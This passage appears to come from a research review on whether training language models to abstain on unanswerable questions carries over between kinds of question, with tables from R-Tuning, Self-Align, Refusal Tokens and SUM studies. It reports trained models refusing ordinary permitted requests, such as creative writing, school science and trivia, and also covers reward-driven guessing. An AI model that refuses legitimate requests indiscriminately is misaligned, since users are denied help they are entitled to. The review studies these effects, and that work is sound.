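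The training data encourage this tendency. Before fine-tuning, the models correctly answered 36–42% of questions in the familiar ParaRel domains, so about six in ten training responses must have expressed uncertainty. A model that said it was unsure whatever the question would have matched most of them.

The refusal table is compatible with strong transfer, no transfer, or anything in between. The calculation doesn't prove that R-Tuning failed to transfer, since it applies to the replacement version, and the paper gives no answer rates for padding, the version behind the more often quoted 87–99%.

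### Four kinds of question, with controls

Deng and colleagues ran a better test of R-Tuning when they used it as a baseline for their own method. They used R-Tuning to train two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and LLaMA-2, on ParaRel, HotpotQA and FEVER in succession. They then tested the models on QnotA and KUQP, the two small sets in which each unanswerable question has an answerable counterpart.

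For a second baseline, they fine-tuned both models on AmbigQA, which has 14,042 real questions. Over half are ambiguous, often because it is unclear which event or person the user means. Training on AmbigQA teaches a model about ambiguity but not specifically about gaps in its own knowledge, so if R-Tuning helps only as much, the benefit probably doesn't come from learning to recognise what it doesn't know.

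The paper's method, Self-Align, has the model write its own training data. It starts with 5,568 ordinary questions with answers and 20 hand-written pairs, five for each of the four kinds of unanswerable question.

- Following the examples, the model rewrites ordinary questions so that they become unanswerable. "Who does Danneel Harris play on One Tree Hill?" turns into a question about her role in an underwater basket weaving tournament.
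- The model writes a response to each new question. Its prompt tells it what is wrong with the question, so it only has to explain the flaw.
- The model scores how far the new question and response differ from the original pair, from 0 to 100, and a program discards those that score 80 or below. Deng and colleagues chose this check because a model that can't tell whether a question is answerable can still tell whether two texts differ.
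- The model trains on what is left, and the whole cycle runs three times.

In the detection test, each model had to label questions as "known" or "unknown" and output nothing else. The scores are F1, rounded here to two decimal places.

| Model and test set | Training | Incomplete | Futuristic | Incorrect | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, QnotA | None | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
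| | AmbigQA | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| | R-Tuning | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| | Self-Align | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Vicuna, KUQP | None | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| | AmbigQA | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| | R-Tuning | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| | Self-Align | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| LLaMA-2, QnotA | None | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| | AmbigQA | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
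| | R-Tuning | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| | Self-Align | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA-2, KUQP | None | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| | AmbigQA | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| | R-Tuning | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| | Self-Align | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

The paper doesn't specify which version of F1 it uses, and this affects how to read the scores. On a balanced set, a model that called every question unknown would get an ordinary F1 of 0.67, higher than many of the trained models. If F1 is instead averaged over the two labels, a model that gives every question the same label scores 0.33. The untuned models score exactly 0.333 in three places, so the averaged version seems more likely. In that case the test does penalise indiscriminate refusal, and guessing would score roughly 0.5.

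R-Tuning's effect varied widely by kind of question. Averaged over the two models and two test sets, it raised F1 by 0.31 for questions about the future, 0.09 for incomplete questions and 0.05 for questions with false premises, and did not change F1 for ambiguous questions. Only questions about the future improved in all four comparisons. With 80 questions of each kind, differences under about 0.1 don't mean much.

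This pattern may arise because a model has no stored answer to who will govern Texas in 2033, just as it has none to a question about an obscure film director, so training on missing facts could plausibly help with both. Recognizing that the Wimbledon trophy has no animal on top takes a different skill. Another possible explanation is the wording of the questions. The hand-written examples about the future consist of pairs such as the governor of Texas in 2033 and in 2003, and if the test questions look similar, the year alone is enough to identify the unanswerable ones.

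The AmbigQA baseline is another reason for caution, because most of LLaMA-2's improvement also appeared after training that had nothing to do with its own ignorance. Fine-tuning on AmbigQA raised LLaMA-2's average over the four kinds from 0.43 to 0.52 on QnotA and from 0.33 to 0.61 on KUQP, while R-Tuning raised it to 0.55 and 0.65. The untuned model was probably giving nearly every KUQP question the same label, and any training that stopped this would have helped. Vicuna's averages were higher to begin with and hardly changed under R-Tuning, going from 0.55 to 0.52 on QnotA and from 0.72 to 0.74 on KUQP.

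Training on AmbigQA did not reliably help even with ambiguous questions. Vicuna's scores on them fell from 0.74 to 0.48 and from 0.83 to 0.64, probably because the training and test questions were ambiguous in different ways. AmbigQA's questions leave unclear which event or person is meant, while Deng and colleagues used puns and ambiguous grammar, as in "The fish is ready to eat. Is the fish cooked?" If training on one form of ambiguity doesn't carry over to another, it would be surprising if training on obscure facts carried over to ambiguous questions.

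Self-Align beat R-Tuning in 15 of the 16 comparisons. It trained the models on all four kinds of question in the test, so its scores are not evidence of transfer. They do show that the models could have done considerably better than they did after R-Tuning, most of all on ambiguous questions. In one case, even direct training didn't help with false premises. Vicuna's score on those questions in QnotA fell from 0.64 before any training to 0.57 after Self-Align.

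Deng and colleagues also had the models give the reason a question was unknown. R-Tuning raised Vicuna's F1 on this task from 0.08 to 0.35 on QnotA and from 0.13 to 0.36 on KUQP, but LLaMA-2 stayed at 0.31 on QnotA and fell from 0.31 to 0.28 on KUQP. A model has to identify what is wrong with a question to correct a false premise or ask for a missing detail, and R-Tuning did not reliably improve this ability.

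Deng and colleagues compared Self-Align with R-Tuning only on labelling questions, which is a different task from responding to them. A model may call the trophy question "unknown" when prompted to classify it but name an animal when somebody simply asks. For open-ended responses, they compared Self-Align only with various ways of prompting the untuned model.

### Removing what the model cannot recall

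R-Tuning's main version still trains a model to state facts it got wrong. Becker and colleagues (August 2026) suspected that this kind of training is a cause of invented answers, so their method removes such facts. A stronger model, gpt-5-mini, splits each written response into separate claims and writes five questions about each claim. The model being trained answers every question twice. A claim is kept if at least two of its five questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. For Qwen3-4B, 79.4% of the claims that depended on factual knowledge passed. Then gpt-5-mini rewrites the response without the claims that failed, or writes a refusal if too little is left.

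In their most informative experiment, they trained models on the same prompts, with 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary responses, and varied only which factual claims the ordinary responses contained. They then asked the models for short biographies of 500 people.

| Factual claims in the ordinary responses | Biographies refused, of 500 |
|---|---|
| All recallable by the model | 214 |
| Half recallable | 13 |
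| None recallable | 4 |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, yet one refused 214 biographies and another refused 4. A simple explanation is that a model can learn to refuse when it can't recall the facts, provided its training examples give answers only when it can. If it is also trained on confident statements of facts it can't recall, failure to recall no longer predicts refusal, and the refusals don't generalise. The prompts were the same in all three cases, so topic and wording can hardly explain the difference. This is fairly good evidence that fine-tuning can tie refusal to something like the model's own lack of knowledge, although it comes from one small model, and the responses also got somewhat shorter as the recallable claims disappeared.

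It is still unclear which unanswerable questions trigger the same signal. In the UnknownBench results from the previous section, the gap in refusal rates between unanswerable questions and controls widened on the two parts with invented words but not on FalseQA.

Becker and colleagues also tested models trained on four other edited versions of the same conversations, and their results make the FalseQA result more convincing. Across all six models, accuracy on FalseQA, counting both correct refusals and correct decisions to answer, stayed between 70.8% and 73.0%, and the model trained with unrecallable claims removed scored lowest. On NEC, accuracy ranged from 61.7% to 69.9%, and the same model scored highest. So changing the factual content of the training data visibly affected how well a model handled invented animals and countries, but barely affected how well it handled false claims about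 familiar things.

This is consistent with the biography results, where the model was also given names it could recall little about. It would be expected if, as the previous section suggested, such training mainly teaches a model to recognize unfamiliar names.

The method also made the model over-cautious on some tasks but not others. On IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions, the trained model refused 30 of 541 prompts. Most of the refused prompts asked for creative writing, which has no correct answer that the model could fail to know. Its errors on maths problems were ordinary slips, and none were refusals.

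### Training compared with a filter

A much easier way to get a model to abstain, without fine-tuning, is to discard the answers it seems least confident in. If this works as well as fine-tuning, fine-tuning may add little to the model's ability to tell good answers from bad, and there would be less new skill to carry over to other kinds of unanswerable question.

One common measure of confidence is semantic entropy. The model answers the same question ten times, a program groups the answers by meaning, and the score is

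H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers say Bulgaria, H is 0. If five say Bulgaria and five say Romania, it is about 0.69. The system then withholds an answer when H is above some threshold. Another option is a probe that predicts from the model's hidden state whether an answer is right.

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuning with filtering by agreement among ten answers. They fine-tuned with a variant of R-Tuning that labels as "unsure" the half of the training questions whose answers varied most. Fine-tuning had higher average precision in all 12 comparisons, across three models and four test sets. On new ParaRel domains, for example, LLaMA-13B scored 80.9 with fine-tuning and 69.1 with the filter.

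Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team, reached the opposite result in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They trained three newer models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B) separately on each of three factual question sets. They point out that a model can lower its error rate just by answering fewer questions, so a fair comparison must hold fixed the share of questions answered, which they call coverage. R-Tuning's coverage ranged from 15% to 74% across the nine combinations of model and question set. For each combination, they set the filter's threshold to match R-Tuning's coverage and measured the share of answers that were wrong.

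| Method, at R-Tuning's coverage | Mean share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% |
| Untuned model, filtered by probe | 24.8% |
| Untuned model, filtered by semantic entropy | 23.6% |
| Model trained for accuracy only, filtered by probe | 20.9% |

Semantic entropy beat R-Tuning in all nine cases. The two teams' results do not strictly contradict each other, because the 2023 filter was applied to models that had already been through ordinary fine-tuning, used a cruder measure of agreement, and was scored on a test that also rewards better answers. The 2026 comparison seems fairer because it filters the model that R-Tuning started from. Still, it cannot show whether R-Tuning did worse because it chose poorly which answers to withhold or because training made the answers themselves worse. The second explanation is quite possible, given what Becker and colleagues found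 about training on facts a model cannot recall.

For a stronger method, Zhang, Wang and colleagues did separate the two. If c is coverage and r₀ is the untuned model's error rate, the error rate among the remaining answers is

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, as a share of the questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the untuned model had got wrong. For example, if an untuned model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and a filter withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong, then c = 0.7, G_ans = 0 and G_dis = 0.8. The formula gives 0.57 − 0.34 = 0.23, which is the error rate on the 70 remaining answers, 16 of which are wrong.

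They applied this to TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method, which beat the filters on the untuned model. At its default setting, 26.9% of its answers were wrong, compared with 31.3% for semantic entropy at the same coverage. But G_dis was practically identical, at 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for the filter, so TruthRL was no better at choosing which questions to decline. Its whole average advantage came from giving better answers (G_ans).

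The same team groups R-Tuning with other methods that test a model on its training questions and label the ones it gets wrong as questions to abstain on. The group includes the fine-tuning in *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2024). Deng and colleagues describe some of that fine-tuning as training a model to attach phrases like "I'm about 90% confident" to its answers. The comparison included only R-Tuning from this group, so the other methods may do better against a filter.

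If the result holds more widely, fine-tuning on wrong answers would mostly teach a model to act on a signal it already had. The training would carry over to an unanswerable question only if that question triggered the signal in the untuned model. Researchers could check this without any training by running the filter on unanswerable questions and their controls. Semantic entropy might well catch a question about the governor of Texas in 2033, because ten samples could produce several different names. It would miss the question about the Wimbledon trophy if the model named the same animal ten times. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested only questions that have answers, so they did not run this check.

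## Fine-tuning on one kind of unanswerable question and testing on another

Researchers have also fine-tuned models on one kind of unanswerable question and tested them on another. These experiments show some transfer, though it is often stronger in one direction than in the other. Where the tests included answerable questions as controls, some of the apparent transfer was a general reluctance to answer.

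### Six kinds mixed together

Amayuelas and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama 2 models on KUQ, with all six categories mixed. They used the base and Chat versions of the 7 and 13 billion parameter models; the Chat versions had already been trained as assistants. For a known question, the training response was the answer. For an unknown one, the response began "The question may be unknown because" and continued with a crowd worker's explanation. They then tested the models on SelfAware and on 1,377 KUQ questions kept out of training. The table gives each score before and after fine-tuning. Lower equal error rates are better, and guessing would give 0.5.

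| Model | KUQ: F1 | KUQ: equal error rate | SelfAware: F1 | SelfAware: equal error rate | Known questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.561 → 0.685 | 0.433 → 0.355 | 0.454 → 0.595 | 0.423 → 0.343 | 25% → 21% |
| 13B | 0.512 → 0.735 | 0.489 → 0.284 | 0.362 → 0.686 | 0.529 → 0.263 | 15% → 24% |
| 7B-Chat | 0.742 → 0.742 | 0.309 → 0.275 | 0.659 → 0.615 | 0.319 → 0.277 | 30% → 21% |
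| 13B-Chat | 0.545 → 0.788 | 0.451 → 0.252 | 0.469 → 0.739 | 0.419 → 0.232 | 33% → 22% |

The two 13B models, which had performed close to chance before fine-tuning, improved the most. On KUQ, the tuned 13B-Chat roughly matched GPT-4, which had an equal error rate of 0.251 without fine-tuning.

On SelfAware, 7B-Chat's F1 fell although its equal error rate improved. The equal error rate measures how well the responses separate known from unknown questions, using the threshold at which the two error rates are equal. F1 also depends on the threshold the researchers use for counting a response as uncertain and on the mix of questions, so it can fall even when the separation improves.

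In this case the threshold probably explains the drop. At the equal-error threshold, the F1 calculated for all of SelfAware's questions would have risen from 0.57 to 0.62 after fine-tuning. The tuned model's reported F1 matches that calculation, but the untuned model's 0.659 is too high, so it must come from a different threshold. A stricter threshold would raise F1 on SelfAware, where controls outnumber unanswerable questions by more than two to one. The fall in F1 is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning made this model worse at telling unanswerable questions from controls.

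Fine-tuning did clearer harm on known questions, where both Chat models lost about a third of their correct answers. Amayuelas and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight and suggest that the models were expressing uncertainty about questions they could have answered. The 13B base model improved instead, perhaps because fine-tuning taught it to answer questions rather than just continue the text. When the team varied the number of training questions from 32 to 1,024, base models started to improve at around 256 and Chat models at around 512.

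These results provide little evidence about transfer between kinds of unanswerable question, because SelfAware and KUQ probably test nearly the same thing. SelfAware's main categories all have rough counterparts in KUQ. The tuned models also did about as well on SelfAware as on KUQ's own test questions, whereas performance would normally drop on a really different kind of question. The word-count classifiers also suggested that the two datasets are similar.

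When a model is trained on all the categories together, we also can't tell which ones it learned from. If it declines to name the winner of the 2040 World Cup, it may have learned this from KUQ's questions about the future, from its unsolved problems, or from both. Amayuelas and colleagues trained a separate 7B-Chat model on each category, but they compared each specialist with the general model only on the specialist's own category. They expected the specialists to do better, and were surprised that the general model beat the specialist on counterfactual questions, which are easy to recognise from phrases like "What if". Training on the other categories may have helped, but the general model was also trained on more data. To measure transfer between categories, they would have needed to test each specialist on the other five.

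### Questions about a passage

Research on reading comprehension has tested more directly whether training on one kind of unanswerable question carries over to another. A model gets a question and a passage, and it should abstain if the passage doesn't contain the answer. This sense of "unanswerable" is narrower, since the answer may be common knowledge, but it resembles the case of missing information.

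*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced the standard dataset, SQuAD 2.0, which adds over 50,000 unanswerable questions to an existing set. Crowd workers wrote these questions to look like answerable ones. For example, one worker took a question about a passage on algorithms for testing whether large numbers are prime, and changed "large numbers" to "decimal digits".

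A much easier way to get unanswerable examples is to pair a question with a random passage. Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchjedhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, tested whether models trained this way could handle harder cases. They fine-tuned T5-XL, a text-to-text model from Google, on real search queries. Some queries came with a passage containing the answer, and others with a random passage and the target response "unanswerable". For the test, ChatGPT wrote two other kinds of passage. When the question was who plays King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*, one passage praised the actor's performance without naming him. The other described Jack Gleeson, the correct answer, in the streets of Dublin but didn't mention the role.

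| Training data | Abstained: random passage | Abstained: passage related to the question | Abstained: passage mentioning the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| Random passages and SQuAD 2.0 | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The model trained on random passages learned almost nothing about abstaining on related ones, and a smaller T5 model gave nearly the same results. Adding SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions to the training raised abstention to about 100% on both new kinds of passage, although neither kind was in the training data. Abstention therefore carried over when training included hard cases, but not from easy cases to hard ones.

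Abdumalikov and colleagues attribute the failure to a shortcut. A random passage is usually about something other than the question, so a model can get every training example right by checking whether the two share a topic. The loss is then already low, so training doesn't push the model to check whether the passage contains the answer. A passage about King Joffrey's actor passes the topic check, so the model answers. The shortcut doesn't work on SQuAD 2.0, because its unanswerable questions are on the same topic as their passages.

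*What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) supports this explanation. It measured the share of a question's words that also appear in its passage. More models correctly answered answerable questions when this overlap was high, and more models correctly rejected impossible questions when it was low.

The failure is more convincing than the success, because Abdumalikov and colleagues don't report how often the second model abstained when the passage did contain the answer. Some of its near-perfect score could be indiscriminate refusal. As they describe it, they added only the unanswerable part of SQuAD 2.0. If so, the model could have learned to answer only when a passage looked like the ones that came with answers in training, and ChatGPT's short paragraphs might not have looked like those. Testing the model on answerable questions with passages by ChatGPT would have settled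 this. They also never trained a model on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions without the random passages, so the 98.3% on random passages isn't evidence of transfer from hard unanswerable questions to easy ones.

### Hard examples do not always carry over

An earlier experiment gives a good reason to doubt that SQuAD 2.0 teaches a general ability. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, fine-tuned BERT, an older language model that picks its answer out of the passage, on SQuAD 2.0 and tested it on simple questions about single sentences. There were 238 answerable questions and two sorts of unanswerable one:

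- 250 "competitive" questions, where the sentence contains a tempting wrong answer. An example is "Where is the loss?" after "She went to Mexico after she lost her seat in the 1997 election".
- 246 "non-competitive" questions, where it contains nothing of the right type, such as "When was the arrest?" after "He was arrested for his crimes".

The model abstained on 78% of SQuAD 2.0's own unanswerable questions, but on 21% of the new competitive questions and 28% of the new non-competitive ones. A sentence with no date in it should be an easy case, so the model had learned something rather specific to SQuAD 2.0.

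Sulem and colleagues then trained BERT on textual entailment before training it on SQuAD 2.0. In textual entailment, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Choosing "neither" is similar to abstaining, because the model must judge that the text doesn't settle the matter. They also tried a version with only two labels, "contradiction" and "non-contradiction".

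| Training | Answerable: F1 | Competitive: abstained | Non-competitive: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 62.4 | 20.8% | 28.5% |
| Three-label entailment, then SQuAD 2.0 | 71.7 | 46.4% | 75.6% |
| Two-label entailment, then SQuAD 2.0 | 78.1 | 26.0% | 47.2% |

F1 here measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. With three labels, abstention rose by 26 and 47 points and the score on answerable questions also rose, so the model hadn't merely become readier to refuse. This is some of the clearest evidence that training on one kind of missing information can help with another. The two-label version used the same amount of data but helped much less with abstention, which suggests that the "neither" label mattered. The best model still answered over half of the competitive questions.

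SQuAD 2.0 alone therefore seems to work poorly in this test, while adding it worked almost perfectly for Abdumalikov and colleagues. The difference might be partly due to T5-XL being much larger than BERT and partly due to the missing controls.

*AGent* (Tran, Do and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing every combination of training and test kinds. Its program makes a question unanswerable by pairing it, unedited, with a closely related passage that lacks the answer. To find hard cases, it retrieves the ten most similar passages, has six models attempt the question, and keeps the pairs that at least two models treat as answerable. Another filter removes pairs whose passage probably does contain an answer. Three experts checked 100 samples from each dataset and found errors in 5–6%.

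Tran and colleagues fine-tuned six models (two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT) on edited questions from SQuAD 2.0, on SQuAD questions with new passages, or on the same sort of data made from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several paragraphs. All the training sets also included answerable questions. The table gives the six models' mean F1, which for unanswerable questions is the percentage on which they abstained.

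| Training data | SQuAD, answerable | SQuAD, edited question | SQuAD, new passage | HotpotQA, answerable | HotpotQA, new passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, edited questions | 84.6 | 79.2 | 49.4 | 51.1 | 59.0 |
| SQuAD, new passages | 87.0 | 29.6 | 81.4 | 63.3 | 50.6 |
| HotpotQA, new passages | 59.1 | 46.1 | 87.6 | 77.8 | 95.9 |

The first two rows are the most useful because the original questions and passages come from the same source and the scores on answerable questions are similar. Each group of models abstained on about 80% of the kind of unanswerable question it was trained on. Models trained on edited questions abstained on 49% of questions with new passages, while those trained on new passages abstained on only 30% of edited questions. A model trained only on answerable questions would presumably rarely abstain, so some of the ability transfers in both directions, but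 much of it does not.

For an edited question, the model has to notice that one phrase doesn't match a passage that otherwise fits, whereas for a new passage it has to notice that the relevant fact is absent. The model may also learn more from edited questions because they are more varied. Abdumalikov and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found false premises, topic errors and missing information among SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions.

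The HotpotQA row shows why the controls matter. The models trained on HotpotQA abstained on 87.6% of SQuAD questions with new passages, more than the models trained on that data. But they also scored 28 points lower on SQuAD's answerable questions. Some of that loss may be wrong answers rather than refusals, because the models had trained on a different style of question, but the 87.6% can't all count as transfer.

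*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) tested newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. A classifier trained on one dataset performed 30.2% worse on average on datasets it hadn't seen. A simpler method, which measures how far the model's hidden state points in a single direction, performed only 7.4% worse. So part of the poor transfer may come from the classifier fitting its own dataset too closely, rather than from the datasets having nothing in common.

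### False premises alone

Training on a single kind of unanswerable question is rarer when the questions come without a passage. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, trained on one unanswerable kind, false-premise questions, along with matching questions whose premises were true. Both sets came from FalseQA, a dataset they created.

They started from the idea that models often have the knowledge they need to reject a false premise. GPT-3 said that tigers' eggs are larger than chickens' eggs, but when asked directly, it correctly denied that tigers lay eggs. If models already have the knowledge, training only needs to get them to use it, and a few hundred examples might be enough.

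The results mostly support this. MACAW-11B, a question-answering model built on T5, rejected 9% of false-premise questions before training and 81% after training on 256 pairs, each matching a false-premise question with a true-premise one. After training on all 1,187 pairs, it rejected 89%, but it also wrongly rejected about 15% of the matching true-premise questions, judging by the reported precision. Training on a model's own wrong answers, as in the previous section, had no comparable effect on false-premise questions, although those experiments used other models.

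Hu and colleagues also tested the model on ordinary school science questions. The fully trained model called 12.6% of them "tricky questions", compared with none before training, and its answer quality, measured by F1, fell from 55 to 32. Mixing a small number of ordinary science questions into training cut the share wrongly called tricky to 1.4% and brought F1 back to 49, with almost no loss on FalseQA. So training on twins with true premises taught the model to tell true premises from false ones within FalseQA, but did not prevent it from doing worse on unrelated questions.

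The study included no other kind of unanswerable question. A habit of checking premises might help a model with a question about an invented country, but it is hard to see how it would help with a question that leaves out a dose or asks about an unsolved problem.

### Questions about time alone

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of training on one kind of unanswerable question and measuring others, in *Refusal Tokens*. They generated about 2,000 training questions from news articles published after the cutoff of Llama-3 8B, the model they trained. One asks what the British public will have the chance to do "in three weeks", and another what exhibition will be on at the Royal Academy "this year". These questions combine events after the cutoff with missing dates, so the model wasn't trained purely on questions about future events. Every training response was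 a refusal that explained the problem with time.

Jain and colleagues added these refusals to Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and responses with hardly any refusals. They then tested the model on two groups of questions it had not been trained on. The first group came from CoCoNot, a dataset by Brahman and colleagues (2024) of requests that a model should decline or answer with qualifications. CoCoNot has five categories (incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported, safety and humanizing), and Jain and colleagues left out its questions about time. The second group, used as controls, consisted of trivia questions from TriviaQA.

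| Refusals | No refusals in training | Refusals of questions about time |
|---|---|---|
| Other CoCoNot requests | about 40% | about 50% |
| TriviaQA controls | about 0% | about 15% |

Training on questions about time made the model refuse other kinds of unanswerable question more often, and as few as 200 examples had an effect. But refusals of trivia questions rose even more, so the gap between the two refusal rates shrank from about 40 points to 35. This isn't transfer by this report's definition, because the model mostly became more likely to refuse questions in general.

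The CoCoNot figure is an average that includes harmful requests and questions about the model's own feelings, so the gain on incomplete questions, for example, could be larger than the average. Jain and colleagues also didn't separate the trivia questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, so some of the new refusals may have been right.

They then added contrast data, with one answerable question about a dated event for every refusal, and the increases on CoCoNot and TriviaQA both disappeared. The model had probably learned a narrower rule about dates that didn't affect its responses to other questions. If so, the earlier rise on CoCoNot came from general caution.

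Another possible explanation is that the contrast data suppressed a useful form of transfer along with the false refusals. The model that wrote the contrast answers had instructions to make up information if necessary, so the data may have included many confident statements that Llama-3 8B could not recall. Becker and colleagues found that training on such statements nearly eliminates refusals on unfamiliar subjects. Repeating the experiment with true contrast answers that Llama-3 8B can recall would distinguish the two explanations.

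The two single-kind studies suggest that training needs both ordinary answerable questions and answerable questions that closely resemble the unanswerable ones. Hu and colleagues included close matches but no ordinary questions and got 12.6% false alarms, while Jain and colleagues included ordinary instructions but no close matches and got about 15%. In both studies, false alarms nearly disappeared once training included both types.

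### Separate markers for separate kinds

Jain and colleagues also trained on all of CoCoNot, which is another mixed design. Training on about 10,000 refusals alongside ordinary conversations raised the refusal rate from 38% to 92% on incomplete requests and from 39% to 78% on indeterminate ones. But it also raised the refusal rate from 1% to 32% on CoCoNot's controls, which resemble requests the model should refuse but should be answered. Adding about 1,000 contrast examples brought that rate down to 18%.

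The paper mainly proposes a refusal token, a special marker that the model learns to produce before any refusal. The model produces a second marker before ordinary answers. A developer can make the model more or less cautious without retraining by setting a threshold on the probability it assigns to the refusal marker. With the single marker and contrast data, refusals of controls fell further, to 13%.

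In another version, each of the five categories had its own marker. When Jain and colleagues blocked one category's marker, refusals in that category dropped and refusals in the others hardly changed. The exception was humanizing requests, many of which also fit other categories. For example, a model asked for stock tips may also lack current information. Lowering the threshold for only the humanizing and indeterminate markers raised refusals in those two categories by 5 and 8 points and left refusals of controls at about 12%. Using the same threshold for the single shared marker raised refusals of controls to 23%.

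So a model can learn to distinguish kinds of abstention well enough for developers to adjust them separately. This doesn't show that they are separate skills in a model without such training, because this model learned the distinction from category labels.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published the full version of this experiment for language models. It would involve training a model on every kind of unanswerable question but one, testing it on the missing kind along with answerable controls, and repeating this for every kind. Training is unlikely to be the obstacle, since KUQ's smallest category has 437 questions and a few hundred examples were enough to change the Llama 2 models. Good controls are harder to get. If the controls were KUQ's trivia questions, a model could pass by using surface cues, even on a kind of unanswerable question it had never seen. The experiment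 would need closely matched answerable questions, like those in FalseQA, for every kind, including unsolved problems.

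## Reinforcement learning that rewards abstention

In the most striking claim of transfer so far, models trained by reinforcement learning on unsolvable maths problems refused up to 99% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, which are mostly about opinion, philosophy and unsettled science. But the study did not test whether the models still answered answerable factual questions. An ablation of Abstain-R1 provides better evidence, and it suggests some real transfer from maths to other subjects.

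### When a guess pays

The scoring rule determines whether guessing is worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If the model has a chance p of being right, a guess earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which beats abstaining only when p is above 50%. For any rewards R (correct), A (abstention) and W (wrong), guessing pays when

p > (A − W) / (R − W).

Ordinary reinforcement learning on maths gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so even an unlikely guess never scores worse than abstaining. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which makes abstention the better choice when the chance of being right is below 10%.

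Other reward rules depend on whether the question has an answer. Shi and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem, 1 for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The model isn't given the label, so its expected reward depends on the chance u that the problem is unanswerable. If p is now the chance of getting the problem right when it does have an answer, abstaining earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)p.

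If a very hard olympiad problem has a 10% chance of being unanswerable (u) and the model has a 5% chance of solving it if it is answerable (p), abstaining earns 0.10 points on average and answering earns 0.045. So this rule can favour "I don't know" on hard problems that do have answers, although it never rewards the phrase on such a problem. The rule Liang and colleagues used for Abstain-R1 subtracts a point for "I don't know" on an answerable question. Under that rule, abstaining on the same problem would earn at most 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 on average, so the model should guess.

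### From unsolvable maths to SelfAware

Shi and colleagues first measured how ordinary reinforcement learning affects refusals. They trained four models on about 40,000 answerable competition problems and tested them on three sets of unanswerable questions: the SUM test set, SelfAware, and UMWP, a set of unanswerable maths word problems labelled by people. Refusals fell for all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% after. The reward encouraged this, since refusing never earned anything. They call the effect the "hallucination tax".

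They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones from SUM. In the table, each arrow goes from ordinary reinforcement learning to the version with SUM.

| Model | UMWP refused | SUM test refused | SelfAware refused | GSM8K (school maths) correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
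| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge rather than rely on surface heuristics. The UMWP results support part of this, because people labelled those problems while o3-mini wrote the training problems. The models therefore learned something about incomplete maths problems that wasn't specific to o3-mini's edits. The small losses on GSM8K also show that the models hadn't started refusing maths in general.

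The SelfAware results are much harder to interpret. Every answerable problem in training was about maths, so the reward did not discourage a model from refusing all questions outside maths. The tests left out SelfAware's answerable questions, so they would not have revealed this behaviour.

Two results support this worry. Qwen2.5-7B refused more often on SelfAware (94%) than on SUM (73%), the type of question it had trained on. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's refusal rate on SelfAware rose 19 percentage points, although the model learned almost nothing about unanswerable maths, so its extra refusals are very unlikely to have come from a skill it learned in the maths training.

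The proportion of unanswerable problems in the training data also matters. When it was 1%, refusals barely changed. When it was 50%, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 95% of unanswerable questions, but its average accuracy on the answerable tests fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's fell from 36% to 25%.

### Adding trivia to the training

Wang and colleagues also used SUM, but they trained their two models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, on TriviaQA questions and tasks that call for long answers as well as on maths problems, 25% of which were unanswerable. They tested the models on the unanswerable parts of SelfAware and SUM and on separate TriviaQA questions.

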